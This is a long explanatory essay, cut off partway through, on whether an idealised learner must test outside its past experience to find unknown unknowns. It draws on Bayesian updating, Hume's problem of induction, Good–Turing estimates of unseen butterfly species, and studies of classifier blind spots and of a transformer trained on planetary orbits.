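# Does a perfect learner need to test outside its past experience to find its unknown unknowns?

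## The question and its terms

Epistemology, a branch of philosophy, studies what a reasoner may justifiably believe. Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies what a procedure can extract from data. Both fields use an idealised reasoner, here called a perfect learner, that draws every correct conclusion from its assumptions and data, with no limit on computation. If it also has a complete model of its possible interactions with the world, can it still meet something new? And if it has unknown unknowns, things it does not know that it does not know, does it need observations from outside its past experience to find them?

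The answer depends on which of at least three meanings of "complete model" is intended, and which of at least four sources a surprise comes from. Two simple answers overlook these distinctions, though each has some merit. One is that a complete model leaves nothing to discover, because nothing can fall outside a list that contains everything. The other is that only the world can surprise a perfect learner, because it has already drawn every conclusion and more thinking would add nothing.

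Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing on February 12, 2002, when asked about the lack of evidence linking Iraq's government with the supply of weapons of mass destruction to terrorist groups. People in US defence procurement were already using the phrase by the late 1960s.

A known unknown is a question the learner can state but has not answered. An "unknown unknown" can be either a possibility the learner has not represented at all or a confident error it has no reason to suspect. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean the confident error. In Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a photo classifier that is unsure whether a photo shows a cat has a known unknown, and someone can ask a person to check. If the classifier is sure but wrong, the error is an unknown unknown, and nobody asks for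 a check. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang use the phrase the same way in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2025).

### How a learner changes its mind

The usual account of ideal learning is Bayesian. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible laws or explanations to which it gives some probability, and a prior, the probabilities it gives them before seeing the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating on evidence in two steps. The learner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

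The encyclopedia's example is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein's general relativity implied. Beforehand, a physicist might have given a probability of 0.2 to "relativity is true and light bends", 0.1 to "relativity is false and light bends anyway", and 0.7 to "relativity is false and light does not bend" (the numbers are invented). The observation rules out the third possibility. The probabilities of the first two rise proportionally to about 0.67 and 0.33, so relativity is now more likely to be true than false.

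The odds between the two surviving possibilities were two to one before the eclipse and remain so after it. Evidence that fits two possibilities equally well doesn't change the ratio between them, however striking the evidence is. A possibility that starts at zero probability stays there, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

Measurements are usually noisy, and then the evidence contradicts nothing outright. Each hypothesis just makes the observation more or less probable, and Bayes' theorem, for two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, becomes

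$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid A)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under B than under A. An observation is discriminating if that ratio differs from 1.

Bayesians disagree about where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, so on their view two perfect learners can see the same data and disagree without either having made a mistake. Objective Bayesians add rules, such as spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

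### Three things a "complete model" can be

**A list of every possible sequence of actions and observations.** In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues fix a set of actions and a set of observations, and call any finite string of action-observation pairs a history. If there are two buttons to press and one of two lights comes on after each press, there are four possible pairs per step and 4^10, or 1,048,576, histories of ten steps. Anyone can write out that list without knowing what the buttons do. The environment is a separate function that takes a history and the next action and returns a probability for each observation. Picking out the "realizable" histories, those with a non-zero probability of happening, requires knowing both the environment and how the agent chooses its actions. So a learner's full list of histories includes every situation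 it could ever meet, but doesn't show which ones those are.

**A list of every hypothesis about the world** is much stronger, because each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the histories. Here completeness means realizability, the assumption that the true law is in the hypothesis class, though the learner need not know which hypothesis it is. Universal prediction, the theory of a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, addresses how long such a list could be.

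**The true law itself.** Here the learner has no rival hypotheses left to compare.

### Four sources of surprise

A learner can be surprised because its hypothesis class did not contain the truth. For example, a patient may have a disease that was not on the physician's list of possible diagnoses. Formal results exist on this kind of unawareness.

The learner can also be surprised when the truth is in its hypothesis class but the data have not singled it out. It may have given the truth a probability of only one in a hundred.

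People can also be surprised by a consequence that nobody had worked out. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory implied the anomalous drift of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known about the drift for at least fifty years. The calculation rightly made him more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a difficulty for Bayesian updating, which is usually read as allowing no change of belief without new evidence and as requiring logical omniscience (knowing every consequence of what one already knows). The case doesn't isolate the effect of working out a consequence, because Einstein had also only just thought of the theory. But it does show that "only the world can surprise you" is false of people. It is closer to true of a perfect learner, which would have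 seen the implication as soon as it had the theory.

Finally, there is chance. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* describes an urn in which 60% of the balls are white. Someone who knows that proportion exactly and reasons perfectly will still draw a ball of another colour four times in ten, on average.

The three complete models differ in which of these sources they remove. A list of sequences removes none of them. A list of hypotheses that includes the truth removes the missing hypothesis, and the true law also removes doubt about which hypothesis is right. Only logical omniscience removes unworked consequences. Chance remains even with the true law and logical omniscience, unless the law is deterministic and the learner also knows the starting conditions.

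### Two laws that agree up to 10

In a simple example, a learner sets an instrument's dial to x and gets a reading y. Under Law A, y = x. Under Law B, y = x for settings up to 10 and y = x + 5 above that. The readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 of the true value. The learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Law A.

The learner now takes readings at settings below 10. A and B assign the same probability to every possible result, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1, even after a million readings. Those readings may be very useful for other purposes, such as checking within minutes whether a third law, under which y = 2x, is true, but they don't help the learner distinguish A from B.

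Then it turns the dial to 11 and reads 16. Law B put the reading at 16, and Law A put it at 11, five standard deviations away. For bell-shaped noise the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(16\mid B)}{P(16\mid A)}=\frac{e^{-(16-16)^2/2}}{e^{-(16-11)^2/2}}=e^{12.5}\approx 268{,}000$$

Dividing by 99 gives odds of about 2,700 to 1 for B, so a single reading in the right place was enough to favor B, which a million readings elsewhere could not do.

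A reading of 13.5, halfway between the two predictions, would have left the odds unchanged, and B becomes the favourite only above about 14.4. If B is true, chance produces a reading below that about 6% of the time. A second reading at 11 reduces the risk of still favouring A to about 0.2%. The prior also matters, though not for long here. A learner that began at ten million to 1 for A would still favour A by 37 to 1 after one reading of 16, but would favour B by about 7,200 to 1 after two.

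The learner in this story had both laws in its class, so before touching the dial it could compare their predictions at every setting and find that they disagree only above 10. Its ignorance was a known unknown, because it could identify the question without the reading at 11, though it needed that reading to answer it.

Suppose a learner that holds only Law A, with probability 1, receives the same data. Under Law A, a reading at least that high should occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. The learner updates correctly by scaling the probability of its only hypothesis back up to 1 and treating the reading as noise, and it does the same with later readings. Bayes' rule has no step for inventing Law B. A human experimenter would suspect almost at once that something was wrong, but she would be stepping outside the updating rule to judge that the data fit the law too badly. A learner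 can do something similar if its designer adds such a check or reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of". For that learner, the reading at 11 is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the problem is.

Both laws could also be false. If the real shift above 10 is 3 rather than 5, readings at setting 11 centre on 14, and each reading of 14 favours B over A by a factor of about 12. After one such reading the learner still prefers A by 8 to 1. After four it prefers B by about 220 to 1, and after ten by more than 700 million to 1, although B is wrong by 2 at every setting above 10. The learner tested outside its past experience, made observations that discriminated between its hypotheses, and updated correctly, yet it became nearly certain of a false law. If the real law instead jumps at 20, a reading of 11 at setting 11 raises the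 odds for A to about 27 million to 1, but A fails at 21.

### New conditions and new information

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same process, under the same conditions, as the data already seen, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distinction matters in machine learning because a model's error rate on a test sample indicates its error rate on further data only if both come from the same source. Without some further assumption, the model's answers on out-of-distribution data can be arbitrarily bad.

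For a learner that has only used settings between 0 and 10, settings of 11 and −50 are both out-of-distribution. But A and B both predict a reading of −50 at the −50 setting, so a test there will not change the odds between them. Testing in a new regime gives no evidence about which live hypothesis is right if they all make the same prediction there. Even a reading far from −50, such as 20, would fit neither A nor B and leave the odds at 99 to 1.

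A setting can also be missing from the record even though the process that made the record can produce it. Suppose the dial sets itself at random and lands above 10 once in a thousand times. Settings above 10 are then part of the ordinary process, but there is a 37% chance that a thousand readings will include none. A learner can wait for one to appear instead of seeking it out. So "outside past experience" may mean outside the record so far or outside the process that made the record. Only data from outside the process are out-of-distribution.

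*Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (2021) treats out-of-distribution samples and unknown unknowns as the same concept. They often coincide, but in the dial example each can occur without the other. At setting 11, the learner that holds both laws is outside its past experience but knows what it doesn't know. With the random dial, if B is true, the learner that holds only A has unknown unknowns because it makes confident errors, even though the data come from the same process it trained on.

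### Hume, Goodman and the 99 to 1

Readings below 10 don't change the odds, so no number of them could have produced the 99 to 1 odds in favor of Law A. That preference came from the prior, and people have long asked what could justify it.

David Hume asked in 1739, and again in 1748, what entitles us to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from past experience, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread always has. As Henderson reconstructs the argument, this inference relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which we could only defend by pure reasoning or from experience. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes, and experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume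 applied this to a perfect learner too. In the passage of his *Enquiry* that Luminarium reproduces, he imagines Adam with rational faculties "entirely perfect" from the start, and holds that Adam could not have worked out from the look of water that it would suffocate him.

Adam has no experience, and the learner with the dial has a great deal, all from one region, but both face the same kind of gap. Under Law B, the course of nature changes at 10, and no observation below 10 rules that out. Bayesian mathematics does not close the gap, and Henderson suggests that the choice of prior may be precisely where empirical assumptions enter.

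The philosopher John Foster tries to defend the preference for A on general grounds. He argues that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than a universal one, and so a worse explanation. That may be a fair reason to consider A more likely at first, but it doesn't seem to justify ignoring B. Many materials behave one way up to a threshold and another way beyond it. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1874 that a physical law may never change perfectly abruptly, but that there is no limit to how nearly abrupt the change could be (reprinted in Today in Science History's *William Stanley Jevons Quotes*). Law B would work as well with a very steep ramp just above 10 as with a jump.

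Nelson Goodman made the trouble worse by attacking the idea that A is the simpler law. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, sets out the definitions. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the same record seems to support "all emeralds are grue", under which emeralds first examined after t will be blue. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so green would seem as contrived to them as grue does to us, because its definition mentions a date.

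The same trick works on the dial. If we define a corrected reading z, equal to y up to 10 and to y − 5 above, then Law B becomes simply z = x, and Law A is the one with a kink at 10.

Norton replies that the argument needs the two vocabularies to be perfectly symmetrical. If they are symmetrical throughout science, we have strong reason to suspect that they are two notations for the same facts, so induction has nothing to choose between. In ordinary cases they are not, and other facts favor one over the other. This seems right for the dial, because the needle moves with y, and nobody can get z without also looking at the setting. But Norton says explicitly that he does not solve the older problem of how well such facts support one continuation over another. Such facts also come from experience, gathered earlier and on other things. If the learner has handled a hundred similar instruments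 and found the jump at 10 in one of them, then 99 to 1 is a fair summary of its record, but whether this instrument resembles those hundred is still Hume's question.

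## Butterflies not yet caught: what a sample says about what it has missed

Alexander Steven Corbet, a British naturalist, spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once each, 74 twice and 44 three times. According to an account by the statistician Bradley Efron, reprinted in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015), Corbet then asked another statistician, R. A. Fisher, how many new species he would see if he went back for two more years. In the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes*, Corbet asks about one more year. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) prints the counts but doesn't mention the question.

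The collection held 620 species. Corbet stopped taking every specimen of a species once he had 24, so the counts are complete only for the 501 rarer species. The numbers of species caught once, twice, and so on up to 24 times were 118, 74, 44, 24, 29, 22, 20, 19, 20, 15, 12, 14, 6, 12, 6, 9, 9, 6, 10, 10, 11, 5, 3, and 3.

Corbet might not have been able to name or describe any species he had missed, and any he had never thought of was an unknown unknown to him. But he could ask how many he had missed, so that number was a known unknown, and his own counts contain much of the information needed to estimate it.

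### The chance that the next specimen is new

Good (1953) showed in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* that the next specimen has about an n₁/N chance of belonging to a species not yet seen, where n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and N is the number of specimens collected. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park.

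Suppose a collector shuffles N + 1 specimens into a random order. The last one belongs to a new species exactly when no other specimen in the pile belongs to that species. Every specimen is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the number of species that occur once in the pile, divided by N + 1. The same is true of a real collection if the order of capture carries no information. The collector has only the first N specimens, but one more changes the number of species that occur once by at most one, so those N are usually enough to estimate the chance.

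The algebra gives the same result. If species i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the population, the chance that the first N specimens miss it and the next one belongs to it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The chance of catching it exactly once in N + 1 tries is N + 1 times that. Summing over all species,

$$P(\text{new})=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N=\frac{E_{N+1}[n_1]}{N+1}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass, the share of the population that belongs to species not yet seen. C. B. Williams, who co-wrote the 1943 paper, ran a light-trap for four years at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. He caught 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of which appeared only once, so the chance that the next moth would be a new species was about 35/15,609, or 1 in 446. We don't know how many butterflies Corbet caught, but it was at least 6,281, so his chance of catching a new species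 next was no more than 2%.

The argument uses the species that the collector has only just caught as a guide to those he has only just missed, so it doesn't depend on what the missing species are. In Bayesian terms, he needs only a catch-all, "a species not in my record", whose probability he can estimate from the counts. Good assumed almost nothing about the population, but he did need random draws from one unchanging population and enough singletons to make n₁ reliable. Machine-learning researchers rely on the same symmetry when they test a model on held-out examples. The collector must also recognise a new species when he sees one. Williams left the moth genus *Eupithecia* out of his counts because its species were too hard to identify.

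A small missing mass can still include many unseen kinds. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, and 14,376 distinct words appear only once, which gives a missing mass of 1.6%. Yet *Empirical Bayes* reports a lower bound of 35,000 on the number of words he knew but never used, more than the 31,534 he used.

### Two more years in Malaya

To predict a whole second period of trapping, suppose Corbet catches each species at random at a steady rate of its own, on average λ specimens in two years. The chance that he catches it exactly k times in the first period is then e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. The chance that he misses it in the first period and catches it in a second one, t times as long, is

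$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)=e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda t-\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!}+\frac{(\lambda t)^3}{3!}-\dots\right)$$

Each term on the right is a power of t times the chance of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. Summed over all species, those chances become the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and so on, and Corbet had observed values for these. The unknown rates drop out. Good and his co-author G. H. Toulmin published the result in 1956. With Φₖ for the number of species caught exactly k times, the expected number of new species is

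$$U(t)=\Phi_1t-\Phi_2t^2+\Phi_3t^3-\dots$$

For a second period as long as the first, t = 1, and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. Efron's version stops at the species caught 15 times, but summing all 24 counts also gives 75.

*Empirical Bayes* gives a standard error of 22.4, assuming that species turn up independently, so two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about 30 to 120. The 119 common species, whose full counts are missing, would each add 1 to the estimate or subtract 1 from it, raising the standard error to about 25. For one more year, t = 1/2 and the sum is 45.2. The chapter prints a standard error of 11.2 there, but its formula gives 5.9.

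The 1943 paper used a different method, Fisher's series, in which a sample of N specimens contains α ln(1 + N/α) species and the constant α measures how rich the fauna is. Doubling a large sample adds 0.693α species. Corbet's α was 135, so doubling his sample would add about 94 species, which is within one standard error of 75.

No further trapping results followed, so nobody knows which figure was closer. A poem that may be Shakespeare's provides a partial test. A scholar found the 429-word poem in the Bodleian Library in 1985. If Shakespeare wrote it, the Good–Toulmin sum predicts 7 words that appear nowhere else in his works. The poem has 9, a difference that chance could easily explain, though most experts still doubt that the poem is his.

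Corbet already had all the evidence for the estimate of 75 when he took down his traps. He lacked only the calculation, which a perfect learner would have done at once.

### Beyond a doubling

For four more years, t = 2, and the same sum comes to about minus 29 million species. The formula multiplies the number of species caught k times by 2ᵏ, so each of the three species that Corbet caught 24 times counts for 16.8 million. If he had caught one of them 23 times instead, the estimate would change by 25 million. The terms would still cancel correctly on average over many hypothetical collections, but Corbet had only one.

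Fitting a smooth curve to the counts keeps the estimate from exploding. One of Fisher's curves gives 123 new species for four more years, which sounds reasonable. *Empirical Bayes* warns that the form of the curve is a mathematical convenience, and describes such projections far into the future as educated guessing.

Cutting the sum off after a fixed number of terms replaces the large swings with a systematic error. Orlitsky and colleagues noticed that this error tends to change sign as the cut-off moves, so they averaged over many cut-offs, which cancels most of it. They measured the error of the averaged estimate as a fraction of the number of new specimens, and proved that for a first sample of n specimens its mean square is at most of order n^(−1/t), whatever the population. They also proved that no estimator can do fundamentally better. The error can shrink to zero as the sample grows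 only if t grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that Valiant and Valiant reached the same logarithmic range at about the same time by another method.

The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and that of a billion is 20.7, so a thousand times more data extends the reach, as a multiple of the sample size, by only half.

Every estimator has difficulty beyond a doubling, not just the Good–Toulmin sum. When the second sample is as large as the first, a hundred times more data cuts the typical error tenfold. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the same increase cuts even the best estimator's error only about threefold when the second sample is three times as large as the first.

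These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be weak where they would be most useful. For a collection of about Corbet's size and t = 2, the bound of Orlitsky and colleagues allows an error of several hundred species. The estimator did much better in their tests on real data. From a random fifth of the words in *Hamlet*, it accurately predicted the number of distinct words in the whole play, which has 4,804 distinct words among 31,999 in total.

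No estimator can give the total number of species without a further assumption, because any number of species may be too rare to have appeared in the sample.

### Another island, another season

All these estimates assume that each species is caught at the same rate in the second period as in the first. Williams's records show what happens when the rates change. Under Fisher's series, M further specimens should add α ln((N + M + α)/(N + α)) new species. The table compares this prediction, calculated from the published counts, with what the traps caught.

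| First sample | Second sample | New species predicted | New species found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths, 1933 | Same trap, 1934 | 25 | 26 |
| Moths, 1935 | Same trap, 1936 | 10 | 18 |
| Capsid bugs, 1933 | Same trap, 1934 | 6 | 20 |
| Noctuid moths, field trap, autumn 1933 | Roof trap 400 yards away, same weeks | 9 | at least 18 |
| Moths, April 1933 | Same trap, July 1933 | 11 | at least 78 |

The last two rows give minimum figures because the paper lists the number of species in each sample but not the overlap.

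The prediction for the moths of 1934 is almost exact, but the one for July is very poor. A moth that flies only in July has a capture rate of zero in April, so no amount of April trapping would reveal it. Corbet warned that, in temperate climates, results from one part of the year usually don't apply to other seasons. Capsid bugs (a family of plant bugs) changed much more from year to year than the moths did. Williams found that half of the 57 capsid species turned up in only one of the four years, compared with 19% of the moth species. The roof trap also looked out over gardens and more varied vegetation than the field trap did.

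No estimator could have predicted the July catch from the April counts alone. A second island might have the same species as the first, or entirely different ones. Any record from the first island is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for dial readings below 10. The next thousand specimens could contain anything from no new species to a thousand. A collector may know from other islands that neighbours usually share most of their butterflies, but the counts don't contain that information.

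Williams also calculated that his trap would take nearly a thousand years to catch 461 species, the number naturalists had already recorded in its county, Hertfordshire. The naturalists had been quicker because they searched different parts of the county, not just one field.

So an observer can use in-distribution data to estimate how many unknown unknowns will appear and how often, but not what they are. The estimate covers only the kinds that the same process, at unchanged rates, will produce before the sample grows past a limited multiple of its present size, and that the observer will recognise as new.

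### Past surprises as a sample of future ones

If we can estimate how many species a sample has missed, perhaps we can estimate unknown unknowns in general. One proposal is to record how much each past surprise changed one's conclusions, treat those changes as draws from a fixed distribution, and use that distribution to predict how much the next surprise will change them.

This can work well when the cases are numerous and alike. *Empirical Bayes* describes a motor insurer with 9,461 policyholders, of whom 7,840 made no claim in a year and 1,317 made one. A close relative of the Good–Turing formula divides 1,317 by 7,840 to predict that customers who made no claim this year will make an average of 0.168 claims each next year. The insurer can use this figure to set premiums without predicting any particular accident.

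Most people have a much shorter list of surprises. Suppose five of them changed a planner's estimate of a project's value by 2, −4, 1, 8 and −2 (invented figures). The average is 1 with a standard error of about 2, so she can't tell whether the next surprise will raise or lower her estimate. If the order of the surprises carries no information, the chance that the next one will be the largest so far is 1 in 6, but it could be any size. If the five were all of different kinds, n₁/N is 5/5, so the estimated chance that the next will be of a new kind is 100%. Five cases are far too few to make that estimate reliable, but it gives no support for assuming that the next surprise will resemble the old ones.

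The order of discovery probably also carries information, because people tend to find the obvious problems first and each surprise changes where they look next. By contrast, catching more butterflies didn't make the remaining species harder for Corbet to imagine.

Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compares two more careful versions, which estimate unknown errors from how much independent measurements of the same quantity disagree. Press's method treats each measurement as either sound or completely wrong, and uses the data to help estimate the probability of each. Bernal and Peacock's method allows every measurement to be off by some unknown amount and its stated precision to be wrong. In Hatfield's case studies, both methods typically about doubled the central uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude.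 Their estimates of those extreme probabilities usually differed by about a factor of ten. Hatfield finds this level of agreement comforting, given how hard it is to extrapolate to low probabilities, but warns that both methods are models and can be wrong.

Both also depend on measurements made in different ways. Astronomers can study the expansion of the universe through exploding stars or through the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If the two methods disagree, there may be a mistake in the physics. Comparing two telescopes that both measure the background radiation may reveal a faulty instrument, but their results can agree perfectly if both rely on the same mistaken physics.

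## Trained models that pass held-out tests and are still wrong

A trained model can agree with its test data for much the same reason that the two telescopes agree with each other. To check a model, engineers usually train it on part of their data and count its mistakes on the part they held out.

This count comes with a guarantee. Suppose the engineers pick n test cases at random from the source that the model will face in use, and do not use those cases to build or choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the gap between the error rate p̂ on the test and the true error rate p on that source:

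$$P\left(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the chance of a gap larger than two percentage points between the model's test accuracy and its accuracy on new cases from the same source is at most about 1 in 1,500. Like Good–Turing estimates, this bound requires only random draws from one source, so the engineers need no theory of how the model works or what law produced the data.

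A held-out test measures a model's average error on cases from one source. A model with a 1% error rate may be wrong about every case of some kind that makes up 1% of the source. If a kind makes up one case in 100,000, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including none. A test of any size will contain no cases of a kind that the source never produces.

### White dogs

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) split 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs equally into a training set and a test set, then deliberately kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training set. A classifier can sort those training photographs perfectly by colour. A classifier that does this will label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and testing it on held-out photographs of black dogs and non-black cats would not reveal the error.

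The colour rule and the true rule are like Laws A and B on the dial, because they agree on every training photograph and disagree about white dogs. A classifier that has learned only the colour rule is like the learner that held only Law A.

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to find such errors in a finished model without seeing its workings or its training data. The searcher has a pool of unlabelled cases, the model's answer and confidence score for each, and an oracle, meaning anyone who can supply the true label. In their experiments, the pool held every test case that the model had put in one chosen class ("cat", for the photographs) with confidence above 0.65, and the searcher could ask the oracle about a fifth of them.

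The first phase sorts the pool into groups. A pattern-mining program proposes short descriptions based on the cases' features, and a second program picks descriptions one at a time until they cover the whole pool. The selection favors groups whose members resemble each other, and differ from other groups, in both their features and the model's confidence. If the model gave similar answers to similar cases, it probably did so for the same reason, so an error in one case suggests errors in the others.

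The second phase treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, which mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit. The searcher draws one case from each group, and from then on draws from the group i with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here ūᵢ is the average payoff from that group so far, Nᵢ is roughly the number of draws from it, and N is the sum of Nᵢ over all groups. With the photographs, a draw has a payoff of 0.8 if it finds an error and −0.2 if it finds a correct label, where the 0.2 is a penalty for using the oracle's time. The second term favours groups that the searcher has hardly tried. Older results count for less because each draw removes a case, and a group with many errors can run out of them. If a group had 90 cases left after an earlier draw and has 45 left now, that draw gets half weight.

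The other three datasets were text. Two had 10,000 snippets each, which models classified as positive or negative in one dataset and as subjective or objective in the other. The researchers removed random subgroups from the training data of both. The third dataset had 50,000 Amazon reviews, and the researchers trained models on reviews of electronics and then tested them on reviews of books.

The grouping concentrated the errors. Their spread across the groups, measured by entropy, was 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. Given these groups, the search rule did better than the other bandit rules on three datasets and narrowly lost to one on the Amazon reviews. The full method also beat four simpler searches: picking cases at random, picking those the model was least sure of, and two ways of picking those least like the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the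 methods by cumulative regret, the reward a searcher loses by not always drawing from the best group. This ranks the methods but doesn't directly give the number of extra errors found. The two searches for cases unlike the training data lost even though they had access to that data and the full method didn't. Being unlike the training data is evidently a poor guide to which cases the model gets wrong.

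The search can find only errors that are already in the pool. It found white chihuahuas because the test half of the photographs contained them. A pool from the same biased source as the training set would have contained no white dogs. The errors must also cluster, and the available features must be able to describe the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, no method does better than blind search. Their method reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to collect the new kinds of case.

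Lakkaraju and colleagues believed theirs was the first algorithm for this problem. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) have since used synthetic examples to study blind spots in language models. A searcher who generates examples needn't wait for the right case to turn up, but whoever writes them must be able to think of the kind of case that is missing.

### Orbits without a force law

A model can also get nearly everything in its test right and fail on a different question about the same cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. The data gave only positions at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions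 accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets too, using the rule that each moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force

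$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had got as far as Newton. Instead of looking inside it, they gave it new tasks with little data and studied how it filled in the rest. In one test, they trained 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of some quantity that depends only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that works from these should give similar answers for planets in similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

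They then trained the network to output the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the others. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to turn its predictions into a law. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

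The network had enough information for this comparison, even though only the nearest-neighbour method received the masses. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone, but Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two true forces from each orbit in the test. The masses don't change along an orbit, so a single true force is enough to fix Gm₁m₂, and with it the force at every other point. They also repeated the exercise with pairs of bodies of comparable mass and got another nonsensical law. The evidence is weaker for general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues tested three from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on only five solar systems, with mostly poor results, and the companies have since released successors to all three.

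Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well with so little understanding. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games until they almost always proposed legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A network doesn't need to tell two such boards apart to predict the next move. Training on games still helped with some other questions about the board. A transformer with that training identified the colour with more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it.

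Predicting orbits didn't require the network to distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's either. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and both sets of laws gave the same positions. Their predictions would differ for a comet that passes close to Jupiter. But a learner already given the relation between force and acceleration could have deduced the inverse-square law from the ellipses, as Newton did. In that sense the network had enough data, but its training task gave it no reason to infer forces.

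Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a network such a reason. They first dealt with a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, and their network never fully learned which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise to the training data to make the network more stable, and then varied how many past positions it could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

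$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t(\Delta t)^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the last two positions can't trace an ellipse through the planet's past, so it has to work out the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can fit the ellipse and continue it. Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly from the internal activity of the two-position network (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect), and the shape of the ellipse from that of the 100-position network (0.998). Each network represented the other's quantities less precisely, at about 0.9.

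The network with the longer context made better predictions, so an engineer who chose by prediction error would have picked the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. Their problem was also easier than the original one, because their simulated sun always had the same mass.

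### Ratings that nobody gave

These researchers could check their models against the truth because they had made the data themselves. But people who run a film website have ratings only for the films that users chose to watch, and they want to know how well a model predicts ratings for all the others. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) worked out when such passively collected data can validate a model at all.

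Nickel treats the truth as a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film, where most entries are unknown. He assumes that the goal is a low average error over the whole table, with every entry counting equally, and that the table has a rank of at most k. This means that k numbers describe each user's tastes, k numbers describe each film, and a rating is the sum of their products. He treats all tables that satisfy this limit and match the known ratings as equally likely. A test is valid if, with high probability over those tables, its estimate of a model's error is close to the true error.

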